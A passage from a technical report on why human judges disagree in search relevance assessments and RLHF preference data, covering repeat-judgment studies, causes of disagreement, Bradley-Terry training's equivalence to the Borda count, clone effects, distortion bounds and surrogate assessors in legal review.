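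Repeat tests on preference data are rarer and much smaller. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of AI assistants that use stored information about a person, ten participants compared the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). They did so 74% of the time when they had first rated it "much better" and 59% when they had rated it "slightly better", but a gap of that size could easily arise by chance in such a small sample.

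These participants resembled primary assessors because they were judging answers to questions from their own chat histories. They still changed their minds about a third of the time. In the simple model above, self-agreement of 68% corresponds to a random error rate of 20%. A switch to "about the same" would also count as a change, so outright reversals may have made up less than a third of the repeated judgments.

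### Which documents and topics divide judges

Webber, Chandar and Carterette found that search systems' own rankings help to predict where assessors will disagree. They gave each document a score, s, that was higher the closer the systems had placed it to the top of their results. They then estimated the chance that a second assessor would accept it, with separate models for documents that the first assessor had accepted and rejected:

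chance of acceptance = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × s))

For documents that the first assessor had accepted for topic 215, a was −2.1 and b was 0.9. A document missing from every system's first thousand results has a score of 0 and an 11% chance of acceptance. A document that every system placed around 135th would have a score of about 3 and a 65% chance of acceptance.

The relationship ran in this direction in over 80% of the models for individual topics. At the fourth TREC, when the first assessor had labeled a document relevant, second assessors almost always agreed if it was highly ranked but disagreed about half the time if it was ranked low. They were also likely to accept a highly ranked document that the first assessor had rejected. A judge whose label conflicts with the systems' rankings may have made a mistake or read the topic in an unusual way, and the correlation fits both explanations.

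Disagreement is harder to predict from the text of a document. In *Document Features Predicting Assessor Disagreement*, Chandar, Webber and Carterette (2013) expected assessors to disagree more about documents that were long, hard to read or unfocused. Assessors did disagree more about unfocused documents, but length had no clear effect, and documents that scored as easy to read produced more disagreement than difficult ones. Many of the disputed easy documents were transcripts of debates, speeches and interviews, which have short sentences but keep changing subject.

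These features were weak predictors on their own. When the researchers used their measure of focus to pick the ten documents per topic that seemed most likely to divide the assessors, an average of 2.5 were disputed. The average would have been 2.2 with random picks, and it was 3.5 when they used the systems' rankings.

Another possible cause is that a second judge doesn't know what the searcher wanted. Wakeling, Halvey and colleagues collected real searches from 20 people, most of them university staff and students (*A Comparison of Primary and Secondary Relevance Judgements for Real-Life Topics*, 2016). For 16 of the searches, the searcher and five other participants judged the same 15 documents. The others agreed with the searcher 79% of the time overall, 84% for questions with a single answer and 75% for open-ended ones. Those who knew more about the subject, or found it more interesting,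 did not agree with the searcher more often.

A majority vote among the five also matched the searcher only 79% of the time. If each of the five had erred independently and at random 21% of the time, the vote would have cancelled most of the errors and matched the searcher about 93% of the time. Where most of the five disagreed with the searcher, they may have shared a reading of the request that the searcher did not intend, the document may have been a hard case, or the searcher may have made a mistake.

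The interviews suggest that interpretation accounted for much of the disagreement. Participants found it hard to decide whether to read other people's requests literally or broadly. One accepted a page because it looked useful, even though it lacked the film release dates the searcher had asked for. Others were unsure whether to reject blogs and opinion pieces. Parry and colleagues' small test with fixed narratives also pointed to ambiguity in the queries.

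Asking judges how sure they are is a poor way to find doubtful labels. More than half of Wakeling and colleagues' participants treated the confidence scale as a measure of how relevant the document was. Al Harbi's assessors had low accuracy on documents with little consensus, even when they reported being certain.

### Error or opinion in legal searches

In e-discovery, a senior lawyer certifies to the court that the right documents have been handed over, and this lawyer's idea of relevance is final. Webber (2012) argues in *Do detailed instructions improve assessor agreement?* that a reviewer who disagrees with this "topic authority" has therefore made an error, whereas two ordinary assessors who disagree may hold different opinions.

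By this standard, errors are common. Webber describes a study by Roitblat and colleagues in which two teams of lawyers repeated a review another team had done for a real case. Kappa was 0.16 and 0.15 between the original team and the new ones, and 0.24 between the two new teams. For TREC assessors, it was 0.45 to 0.51.

Grossman and Cormack (2011) concluded that the great majority of assessors' errors in such reviews were inarguable failures to follow the written guidelines. Their evidence came from a TREC task in which participants could appeal labels to the topic authority. But Webber, Chandar and Carterette point out in *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* that participants appealed only labels they already considered inarguably wrong. The sample therefore probably left out debatable cases.

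If vague instructions cause much of the disagreement, detailed ones should reduce it. Webber tested this with two high-school interns, who judged some emails using a short topic statement and others using five pages of guidelines from the topic authority. They then reviewed both batches together.

| Kappa between | Short statement | Detailed guidelines | Joint review of the two batches |
|---|---|---|---|
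| The two students | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.99 and 0.95 |
| First student and official labels | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.68 and 0.67 |
| Second student and official labels | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.69 and 0.67 |

The guidelines made no significant difference. The joint review removed nearly all the disagreement between the students but brought only one of them closer to the official labels, and Webber suspects that this student adopted the other's view. The experiment involved just two judges and one topic, so it is weak evidence about guidelines in general. But it shows that judges can agree almost perfectly and still differ from the person whose standard counts. Developers who ask judges to confer until they agree risk the same result.

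### Ten causes of disagreement in preference data

Preference training usually has no topic authority, so researchers must infer the causes of disagreement from the answers. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined the individual labels behind two public datasets: MultiPref, with about 10,000 pairs of answers and four judges per pair, and HelpSteer2, with about 12,000 pairs and three to five judges per pair. The researchers called a pair "diverging" if judges favored different answers and at least one preference was more than slight. This was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Zhang and colleagues restored the high-disagreement pairs that the public version of HelpSteer2 had left out.

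They drew up a list of causes of disagreement from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset. A pair could have several causes, so each column adds up to more than 100%.

| Cause | Example of what judges may differ over | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear request | Which reading of the prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Length | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Whether to use lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
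| Aesthetic taste | Which poem or story is better | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much the user already knows | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether the risk justifies refusing | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether the system should attempt the task | 4% | 4% |
| Answering or refusing | Whether any answer is acceptable | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | How to decline | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the answers | Whether a mistake is present or serious | 14% | 24% |

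Most disagreements involved style or an unclear request. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the disagreements reflect differences in taste or perspective more than judges' mistakes. The table is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because none of its ten causes is a careless judge, and "Errors" refers to mistakes in the answers. The researchers also inferred the causes by reading each pair, so they could attribute a disagreement between a 50-word answer and a 350-word one to length even if a judge had clicked at random. To check the method, three of the researchers labeled another 50 pairs from each dataset, and agreed with a kappa of 0.59 and 0.58.

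The overall rates do not rule out random error either. Four judges who shared one standard but each erred 12% of the time would split on 40% of pairs. This figure is only roughly comparable to MultiPref's 39% because the calculation ignores ties and slight preferences. Still, it shows that researchers need repeat judgments before they can attribute most disagreement to taste.

Part of the disagreement may come from forcing people to choose. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) let 20 people in Malaysia accept as many of three answers as they liked and asked them to explain each decision in writing. For 79% of 107 prompts, at least two answers were accepted by two of the prompt's three judges. The researchers give the date of Malaysia's independence as an example of a question that can have two right answers, since Malaya became independent in 1957 and Malaysia formed in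 1963.

Participants accepted 65% of all answers, and judges who accepted answers at random at that rate would produce a figure of about 80%. The 79% therefore mainly reflects how willing people were to accept answers. Even so, a forced choice would have recorded a winner and a loser in many cases where the judges were content with both. The written reasons help identify cases where two acceptable answers rest on different readings of the question.

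### Judges who may have no opinion

Some labels may not express any preference at all. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave almost unrelated answers when interviewers asked them the same political question at different times. They seemed to have had no opinion and to have supplied one anyway. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this also happens in RLHF, and they divide judges' responses into four types:

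- **Non-attitude:** the judge has no preference but has to answer.
- **Constructed preference:** the judge forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out, so it may change with the wording or context.
- **Measurement artifact:** the answer results from a faulty task or from a judge who misunderstood it or did not read carefully. This is a problem with the label itself, whereas "artifact" elsewhere in this report means something a model learns.
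- **Genuine preference:** the answer reflects the judge's values or tastes, though these may not be fully settled.

They first looked at PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, and found 44 cases in which one person had scored the same answer to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 at different times. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

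The researchers selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent, so the cases show that large reversals occur but not how often. The researchers also acknowledge that the classification is their own interpretation. They classified a case as a non-attitude when they could not imagine anyone having a real preference about it, which partly explains why all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar small talk fell into that category. A greeting's score might also depend on the conversation around it or on the other answers the person had just seen.

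Their second test used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. The researchers chose three pairs of prompts they considered equivalent in meaning. In 16.7% of 281 comparisons, the same person's ratings of the two prompts differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. In a less closely matched pair, one prompt asked which degrees senior executives at Goldman Sachs usually hold, and the other asked where the bank's chief executive went to college. A judge could reasonably see a difference between a question about a group and one about an individual.

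The more consistent half of the judges rated prompts as 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Removing the highly inconsistent judges changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. If the inconsistency had been random noise around a shared view, removing those judges should not have shifted the average so much in one direction.

The rating scale itself might also explain the link. A person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which could make harsh judges look more reliable. Removing judges at random would also change some close verdicts. Even if the inconsistent judges are less reliable, excluding them changes whose views count. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so developers could not easily screen for it in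 advance.

They also consider the objection that existing statistical models could handle the problem by estimating each judge's reliability. They agree that such models can be extended, but argue that a person with no opinion and a person whose opinion depends on the wording need different treatment. They answer the objection that the judges were simply inattentive by pointing out that inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks. This is only a partial answer, because someone can pass a check and still skim the next greeting. They concede that nobody knows how common these problems are in the data used for deployed systems, or whether removing inconsistent judges would improve a reward model.

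### Changes in a judge's state

A judge's standard may also shift with fatigue or distress. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that people who work under prolonged strain may come to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional validation. If a fraction f of the labels come from judges in this state, and the state raises their chance of choosing the validating answer by d, the overall chance rises by f × d. If f is 20% and d is 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53% to 47%. In a Bradley–Terry model, this raises the validating answer's score by about 0.12 relative to the other answer's.

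Collecting more labels would not remove this shift, because the shift is in one direction. Shared working conditions would also make the data less informative than their size suggests. In one of the paper's illustrations, 1,000 judges working in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide only as much information as 48 independent judges.

All these numbers are hypothetical. It is documented, however, that content moderators and people who label harmful material have often worked under severe psychological strain. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say it is still unknown whether people who compare AI answers work under similar conditions, and whether strain changes their choices. Their most direct prediction is that judges should prefer validating answers more strongly as their cumulative exposure to distressing material grows. Only AI developers and their contractors hold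 the records needed to test this. Scholer and colleagues found effects of judging order, which make it plausible that a judge's choices change over time, but those effects had nothing to do with distress.

### Tests that separate the causes

Repeated items, reworded items, several judges per item, and written reasons can help distinguish these explanations. The table gives the result to expect if one cause dominates.

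| Cause | Same judge, same item | Same judge, reworded item | Several judges | Written reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | Choice sometimes changes | Changes about as often as on an exact repeat | A majority vote removes many errors | May not fit the choice |
| Different reading of the task | Choice is stable | Stable unless the new wording settles the ambiguity | The same people side together on similar items | Describe different tasks or criteria |
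| Taste | Choice is stable | Choice is stable | The same people side together on similar items | Describe the same task but value different things |
| View formed on the spot | Stable if the context is the same | Choice often changes | Split depends on wording and context | Mention whatever stood out |
| No opinion | Choice often changes | Choice often changes | No lasting groups | Vague or generic |

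Disagreements over taste look almost identical in the results to disagreements over what the task means, until judges explain their choices. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of one person who takes "helpful" to mean informative and another who takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both of whom could pass every consistency test. If judges disagree because the instructions are unclear, the developer can rewrite the instructions, but this won't help if judges understand the task and still disagree. Written reasons are imperfect evidence, however, because people may invent a justification after choosing.

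None of the preference studies described here used all four tests. Zhang and colleagues had several judges per pair but no repeats, while the ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their choices but each judged different material. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that developers could keep costs down by repeating only a small subset of items, but a very small subset would give imprecise estimates. With 100 independent repeats, a self-agreement rate of 73% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, which is enough to distinguish it easily from 100% but only just from 85%.

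## Theory: what a single score converges to when judges differ

When judges consistently disagree, Bradley–Terry training combines their choices in a way that, under some simplifying assumptions, matches the Borda count, a voting rule from the eighteenth century. Random mistakes are simpler to analyze than consistent disagreement.

### Random mistakes shrink the gaps between scores

Imagine that judges would choose answer A over answer B with probability p if they never slipped, and that each label then has a probability e of flipping, whatever the answers contain. A recorded choice of A is either an intended A that did not flip or an intended B that did:

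observed rate = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p

If p is 0.9 and e is 0.2, the data show judges choosing A only 74% of the time, and A's lead in the fitted scores falls from 2.20 to 1.05. The order of the two answers doesn't change as long as e is below one half, because the observed rate then stays on the same side of one half as p.

More labels can make up for the smaller gap. A developer needs roughly 1 / (1 − 2e)² times as many to distinguish the observed rate from an even split with the same confidence, or 2.8 times as many when e is 0.2. An error rate that high is plausible, since the ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* would have had it if all their changes of mind were random slips. A developer who has estimated e from repeat judgments can also undo the shrinkage by solving the equation for p.

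These results hold only if the error rate e is the same for every pair. Judges may make mistakes more often on technical answers than on simple ones. With an error rate of 0.3, a technical answer that should win 80% of its comparisons wins only 62%. With an error rate of 0.05, a simple answer that should win 70% wins 68%. The simple answer then wrongly ranks above the technical one, and collecting more labels would only make that ranking more certain.

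### Hidden context and the Borda count

To describe consistent disagreement, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, wrote the value of an answer as u(a, z), where a is the answer and z is the hidden context. In their model, a judge always picks the answer with the higher value in that context. The reward model never receives z, so it learns from choice rates averaged over all contexts:

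P(a over b) = share of contexts in which u(a, z) > u(b, z), counting ties as half

In one public dataset, for example, the hidden context is the judge's task. Some labels record which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful, and a model trained on both gets no input showing which question the judge was answering. The average is taken over labels, not people, so a judge who supplies a tenth of the labels has a tenth of the influence.

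Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by their Borda count, which is their average win rate against the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs sampled uniformly at random, and a model that can score each answer independently of similar ones.

The main step is short. When the loss is at its minimum, a small change to one answer's score cannot reduce it further. The slope of the loss with respect to s(a) is proportional to the sum, over all other answers b, of the predicted chance that a beats b minus the actual chance. Setting the slope to zero gives

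sum over b of 1 / (1 + e^(s(b) − s(a))) = sum over b of P(a over b)

The fitted model therefore matches each answer's average win rate, though its prediction for any particular pair may be wrong. Raising s(a) raises every term on the left. If each answer also counts as tied with itself, all answers face the same set of opponents, so an answer with a higher average win rate must have a higher score.

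*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo in 1929. Zermelo and several later authors assumed that the choices followed a Bradley–Terry model. The ranking result doesn't need that assumption, so it applies to judges who disagree. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives a similar result for direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains the language model on people's choices without a separate reward model.

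The theorem also extends the argument about random flips to any number of answers. If e is the same for every pair, flips shrink every average win rate's distance from one half by the same factor, so the Borda order stays the same.

### A ranking that no judge holds

Suppose 60% of judges rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Everyone prefers B to C, and 60% prefer A to both B and C.

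| Answer | Wins against the other two | Average win rate | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 0.60 | 1.24 |
| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 0.70 | 1.55 |
| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 0.20 | 0 |

The model ranks B first, then A, then C, although 60% of judges prefer A to B and no judge ranks them in that order. It predicts that A beats B 42% of the time and beats C 78% of the time, when the true rate is 60% for both. More data would not remove these errors, because a Bradley–Terry model requires A's score lead over C to equal A's lead over B plus B's lead over C, and no scores that meet this requirement can reproduce the true rates.

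If the developer leaves out C, A wins by 0.41. When the developer samples both answers in each pair from the same mix, B comes first only if C makes up more than a fifth of that mix. C is a poor answer that nobody ranks first. It affects the result only by showing that everyone who compares B with C prefers B, while 40% of judges prefer C to A.

Reducing the labels for each pair to a majority verdict before training can also change the winner, even though it looks like data cleaning. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent AI projects do this. The fitted scores then follow the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head majorities they win. Answer A wins both of its contests by majority, so it would come first. Taking a majority verdict is possible only for pairs that several judges have labeled.

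### Near-duplicate answers change the result

Language models often produce the same answer in slightly different words, which also changes the mix of opponents. If someone adds three rewordings of B to the example, B loses first place even though no judge has changed their mind. A's average win rate remains 0.60, but B's falls from 0.70 to 0.58 because three of its five opponents are now copies of itself, which it beats only half the time.

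*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) calls a training method robust to approximate clones if adding a near-copy of an existing answer barely changes the scores. It proves that standard Bradley–Terry training lacks this property and proposes a weighted version that has it. An answer's weight is the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data. Two near-copies split a region between them, so together they count for about as much as one of them would alone.

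The researchers also tried both methods with neural networks. They used a language model to write descriptions of Paris and simulate three types of judge, who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. With standard training, romance had the highest average reward on the original dataset, but art had the highest after the researchers added near-duplicate descriptions. The weighted method gave each topic roughly the same reward on both datasets.

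The judges were simulated and the prompt was chosen to illustrate the problem, so this case shows that duplicates can change which answers a network scores higher, but not how often they do. Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary answers to "Describe Paris" might be more balanced. The fix also requires the developer to decide how to measure distance between texts. If a polite refusal and a curt one are far apart by that measure, they will count as separate answers.

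The ranking a preference model learns depends partly on how often each answer appears in the data, even if every label is honest and careful. That frequency depends on the language model that wrote the answers, so the ranking can contain artifacts that don't come from the judges' preferences.

### When a minority cares more

The Borda count records which answer wins each comparison but not how strongly the judges prefer it. Suppose 80% of judges mildly prefer the alternative to an answer, a difference of −1 for the answer, and 20% strongly prefer the answer, a difference of +10. On average the answer is 1.2 points better, since 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = 1.2. But it wins only 20% of comparisons, so its fitted score is 1.39 below the alternative's.

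If judges sometimes chose inconsistently, the gap would narrow but not close. Under a Bradley–Terry formula with these differences, the mild opponents would pick the answer 27% of the time and the strong supporters almost always, for an overall rate of 42%. The formula levels off at large differences, so a difference of 10 produces hardly more votes than a difference of 5.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with an imaginary chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. RLHF would teach the chatbot to mention the grant less often, which would slightly improve its answers for most users but badly harm the few who need the money.

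The majority doesn't have to oppose the better answer for this to happen. In another of their examples, each head-to-head majority favors the answer with the higher average value, and training still gets the order wrong:

| Answer | Value to judges | Average value | Average win rate against the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 for 60%, 0 for 40% | 6.0 | 0.60 |
| B | 3 for 90%, 1 for 10% | 2.8 | 0.65 |
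| C | 2 for everyone | 2.0 | 0.25 |

The 10% who give B only 1 are among those who give A 0. A beats both B and C by 60% to 40% each, but B beats C by 90% to 10%, which is enough to put B first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that the Borda order matches the order of average values if judges' departures from the average value are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. Disagreement is therefore most harmful when some answers are much more divisive than others. Zhang and colleagues' list of causes suggests that this is common, since safety and the choice between answering and refusing divide judges on some prompts and are irrelevant to others.

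### What pooled choices cannot reveal

No algorithm can always recover the average value from pooled choices alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues compare two populations. In the first, half the judges value B 3 points above A and half value it 1 point below, so B is better by 1 point on average. In the second, half value B 1 point above A and half value it 3 points below, so B is worse by 1 point on average. Both populations split evenly between A and B, so any method that uses only the pooled choices must rank the answers the same way in both cases.

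In that example each judge always makes the same choice, so the choices don't show how strongly the judges feel. Procaccia and colleagues proved a similar result for judges whose choices do follow Bradley–Terry formulas. Even with two judges, two answers and unlimited labels, any algorithm's estimate of the average values can be off by an arbitrarily large amount. Halpern and colleagues explain that pooled choices would be enough to recover the average if the chance of choosing an answer rose linearly with the strength of preference. The Bradley–Terry curve isn't linear, so two different mixtures of judges can produce the same choice rates.

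Collecting a different kind of data can help when more of the same kind cannot. Halpern and colleagues cite work showing that two comparisons from each judge can be enough to identify the whole mix of judges, under structural assumptions such as values that depend linearly on known features of the answers. Asking judges to pick the best of three answers can also help, as can recording how long they take to choose. Another approach is to use distributional reward models, which predict a range of scores for each answer instead of one.

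Two comparisons from the same person are useful only if the developer knows one person made both, which standard training records don't show.

### Reasons to misreport

Since the score works like a vote, judges can sometimes get a better result by misreporting their preferences. In the three-answer example, B wins if the 60% who like A best answer honestly. If they all claim to prefer C to B, B's average win rate drops from 0.70 to 0.40, C's rises to 0.50, and A wins with 0.60. Slightly more than a third of them would be enough, because B falls behind A once more than 20% of all judges misreport.

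Voting theorists have long known that voters can manipulate the Borda count, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that this makes RLHF vulnerable. Manipulation requires some knowledge of what other judges prefer and which answers the developer will compare. A contractor who sees each pair once probably has neither this knowledge nor much motive to use it, but users who rate a public chatbot's political answers might have both.

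*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes one proposed defense, a training method called Median-of-MLEs that is approximately strategyproof, meaning that a judge can gain little by lying. The paper itself studies rules that remove the incentive to lie entirely. Its main example is random dictatorship, in which one randomly chosen person's preferences decide the outcome, but a model trained under that rule would reflect a single judge's idiosyncrasies.

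### How far the result can fall from the best average

Even if a method cannot find the answer with the highest average value, it may come close. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured the possible loss with a ratio that they call distortion:

distortion = best achievable average value / average value of the method's choice, in the worst case

Each judge assigns every answer a value between 0 and 1 and chooses between answers by a Bradley–Terry formula applied to those values. A parameter β sets how reliably the judge picks the answer they value more. When β is 5, a judge who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99.3% of the time.

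Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose β = 5 and about 9% of judges value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0, while the remaining 91% value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.04. Every comparison is then an even split. The special answer has an average value of about 0.092, which is 2.5 times the 0.036 of each other answer, but the choice rates are the same for all of them. If each judge provides only one comparison and there are many answers, no method can do much better than guessing.

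Gölz and colleagues also showed that the Borda count's distortion is at most the square of this unavoidable loss. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, proved that the distortion is at most twice the unavoidable loss when judges rank all the answers. Their bound is tighter when β exceeds about 3.8. The last column of the table uses the lower of the two bounds.

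| β | Chance of picking an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Loss that no method can avoid | Upper limit for the Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 5.07 |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 5.00 | 10.00 |

The guarantees get worse as judges become more reliable, because a perfectly consistent judge reveals only the order of their preferences. A judge who hesitates over small differences and rarely over large ones also reveals something about how strong those preferences are. Careless clicking unrelated to the answers doesn't provide this information.

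These limits concern the choice of a single best answer. The penalty that keeps a language model close to its starting point can make the loss much larger. Gölz and colleagues describe a case in which judges mostly compare other answers with an answer C that the model almost never writes. Suppose β is 5 and 97% of judges value A at 0.2, B at 0 and C at 1, while the other 3% value B at 1 and both A and C at 0. If C makes up 99% of the sampled answers, B scores higher than A because it beats C slightly more often than A does. The penalty keeps the model from switching to C, so RLHF pushes it toward B, which has an average value of 0.03, instead of A, which has an average value of 0.19. The loss in cases like this can grow exponentially with β.

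*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) traced the exponential loss to a mismatch between the answers that judges compare and the answers that the language model tends to write. The loss was first taken to mean that RLHF fails badly when people disagree. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues studied a version of RLHF that limits extreme rewards. Its distortion is within a constant factor of the best possible when there is no mismatch; otherwise, the loss grows with β and the size of the mismatch, but not exponentially in β.

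Developers can keep the mismatch small by collecting comparisons on answers from the model they are about to train, whereas reusing an old dataset for a very different model makes it larger. A good average can still leave a particular group badly served, and *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) examines this separate problem.

### The case for the Borda count

In the three-answer example, B is a sensible winner because every judge ranks it first or second, while 40% rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favoring broadly acceptable answers over those with narrower but stronger support. That is a reasonable goal for a chatbot that has to give similar answers to millions of people.

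Alipour and Goyal's results support this view. Their upper limit for the Borda count doesn't depend on the number of answers, whereas rules that use only first choices can do far worse as that number grows. The Copeland rule has the same upper limit as Borda, so their results give no reason to prefer one over the other.

Ignoring strength of preference also offers some protection. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. In the example with values of −1 and +10, the arithmetic is the same whether the 20% are students who need financial aid or fanatics.

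Critics of the Borda count object that it rewards blandness, since a distinctive answer that some people love and others hate tends to lose to one that nobody minds. A more basic problem is that most developers never chose this rule. They adopted a formula to estimate a shared standard, and the Borda count follows from that formula. Its result also depends on the mix of answers being compared, which developers may have assembled for convenience. Election officials settle the list of candidates before anyone votes, but preference datasets have no comparable safeguard.

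### From ideal scores to neural networks

The Borda theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a model that can give every answer its own score. Real reward models are trained on far less data. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, note that judges usually compare each answer only once, so N answers yield N/2 comparisons. Estimating N separate scores would take at least on the order of N log N. A public leaderboard that ranks 130 language models has 1.7 million comparisons, or more than 26,000 per model. A reward model has far fewer per answer, so it has to infer most scores from similar answers.

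Sun and colleagues proved that a suitable neural network's predicted choice rates approach the true ones as the data grow, provided that the true reward varies smoothly with the text's features and training comes close enough to the lowest possible loss. They assume that each answer has one true value and that differences between judges act like independent random noise, which isn't the case when judges consistently prefer formal language.

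Sharing information between answers can also break guarantees that hold for separate scores. If every judge prefers one answer to another, the Borda count always ranks the preferred answer higher. Halpern and colleagues report that this guarantee can fail when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, even if the developer knows every judge's preference on every pair. The same weights determine all the gaps between scores, so the fit may rank one unanimous pair wrongly to do better on many others. Later work extended the result to richer types of model. These are constructed cases, so they don't show how often a large network makes this mistake.

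Siththaranjan and colleagues compared the theorem with a trained model in a small simulation where each answer was a number between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, everyone valued an answer at its number. Above 0.8, its value was either twice the number or zero, with equal probability. The average value rose steadily across the whole range, but at 0.8 the average win rate dropped from about 0.9 to 0.45. The learned scores closely followed the win rates. This was a much easier test than judging text, because each answer was described by only one number.

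The order of the scores still isn't enough to predict what RLHF will do with them. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to put answers in the right order, which is true when a system picks the highest-scoring answer. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) points out that two sets of scores with the same order can lead to different language models when training includes the usual penalty. In the ideal case, RLHF multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(k × score), where k is larger when the penalty is weaker. In the three-answer example, B's lead of 0.31 over A multiplies B's probability relative to A's by 1.4 when k is 1, and by 22 when k is 10.

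The line between hidden and visible context is also less clear in real data than in the theoretical model. When Siththaranjan and colleagues first trained reward models on the combined helpfulness and harmlessness labels, the prompt often indicated which standard applied, because most harmful requests came from the harmlessness set. The models scored harmful requests on harmlessness and ordinary ones on helpfulness instead of averaging the two. A network could learn an individual judge's standard in the same way if that judge labeled most of the prompts on one subject.

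## Search classifiers trained on one judge and scored by another

Search researchers test whose standard a model learns by training a classifier on one person's labels for a topic and scoring it against another person's labels for the same topic.

The test has a practical use in legal document review. The topic authority, a senior lawyer, has the final say on relevance, but junior lawyers often label the training examples because the senior lawyer's time is expensive. The classifier then sorts the remaining documents based on their labels, and the result has to satisfy the senior lawyer.

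Researchers call the person whose view counts the authority and the person who labels documents in their place the surrogate. To measure how much worse a classifier performs when it learns from a surrogate, they need documents that both people have labeled. They train one classifier on the surrogate's labels and another on the authority's, then score both against the authority's labels. Without the second classifier, a poor score might only mean that the topic is hard to learn.

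### The cost of a surrogate

Webber and Pickens (2013), in *Assessor disagreement and text classifier accuracy*, used the labels from Voorhees's study to compare classifiers trained on the scoring assessor's own labels with classifiers trained on another assessor's. Training on another assessor's labels made yes/no classification significantly worse. Ranking suffered less, but a reader would still have to read 25% further down the list on average to find the same number of relevant documents.

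Yes/no classification is hurt more than ranking, partly because it needs a cut-off as well as an order. Suppose an authority accepts the best 200 documents in a collection, while a stricter surrogate with the same idea of relevance accepts only the best 100. A classifier that copied the surrogate perfectly would put the documents in the right order but reject half of those the authority accepts. The drop in ranking performance is therefore the better guide to preference training, where a judge who has to pick one of two answers can't reject both.

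Webber suggested a reason why ranking holds up, as reported in *Less Is More* (2013) on the lawyer's blog e-Discovery Team. Documents that a trainer wrongly marks as relevant may share much of their vocabulary with the relevant ones. The classifier then learns less about which words signal relevance, but still enough for the ranking to work. A trainer who consistently accepts a different kind of document would do more damage.

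Webber cautioned in a comment on another part of the series (Losey, 2013, *Less Is More*) that the data were not very representative of legal work. A cheaper trainer might also save money overall, despite the extra reading. Gordon Cormack, another search researcher, commented that studies of training errors in document review had found "not much" impact.

Two years later, Roegiest, Cormack and colleagues (2015) showed in *Impact of Surrogate Assessments on High-Recall Retrieval* that the impact could be large. They re-analyzed data from earlier studies, using classifiers that receive all their training labels at once and then rank the documents. When a single surrogate trained the classifier, a reviewer often had to read much further down the ranking to reach the same recall. This matters a great deal to lawyers who have to find nearly every relevant document, since one unusual group of documents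 near the bottom can add a lot of reading.

Combining labels from several surrogates reduced the loss, as did having a surrogate mark borderline documents as relevant. With these changes, the rankings matched and sometimes beat those from classifiers trained on the authority's own labels.

Using several surrogates probably helps because each misses different kinds of relevant documents, so together they give the classifier a wider range of examples. A majority vote might lose this benefit, since it throws out documents that only one person accepts. In Wakeling and colleagues' study, a vote among five participants predicted the searcher's judgments no better than individual participants did.

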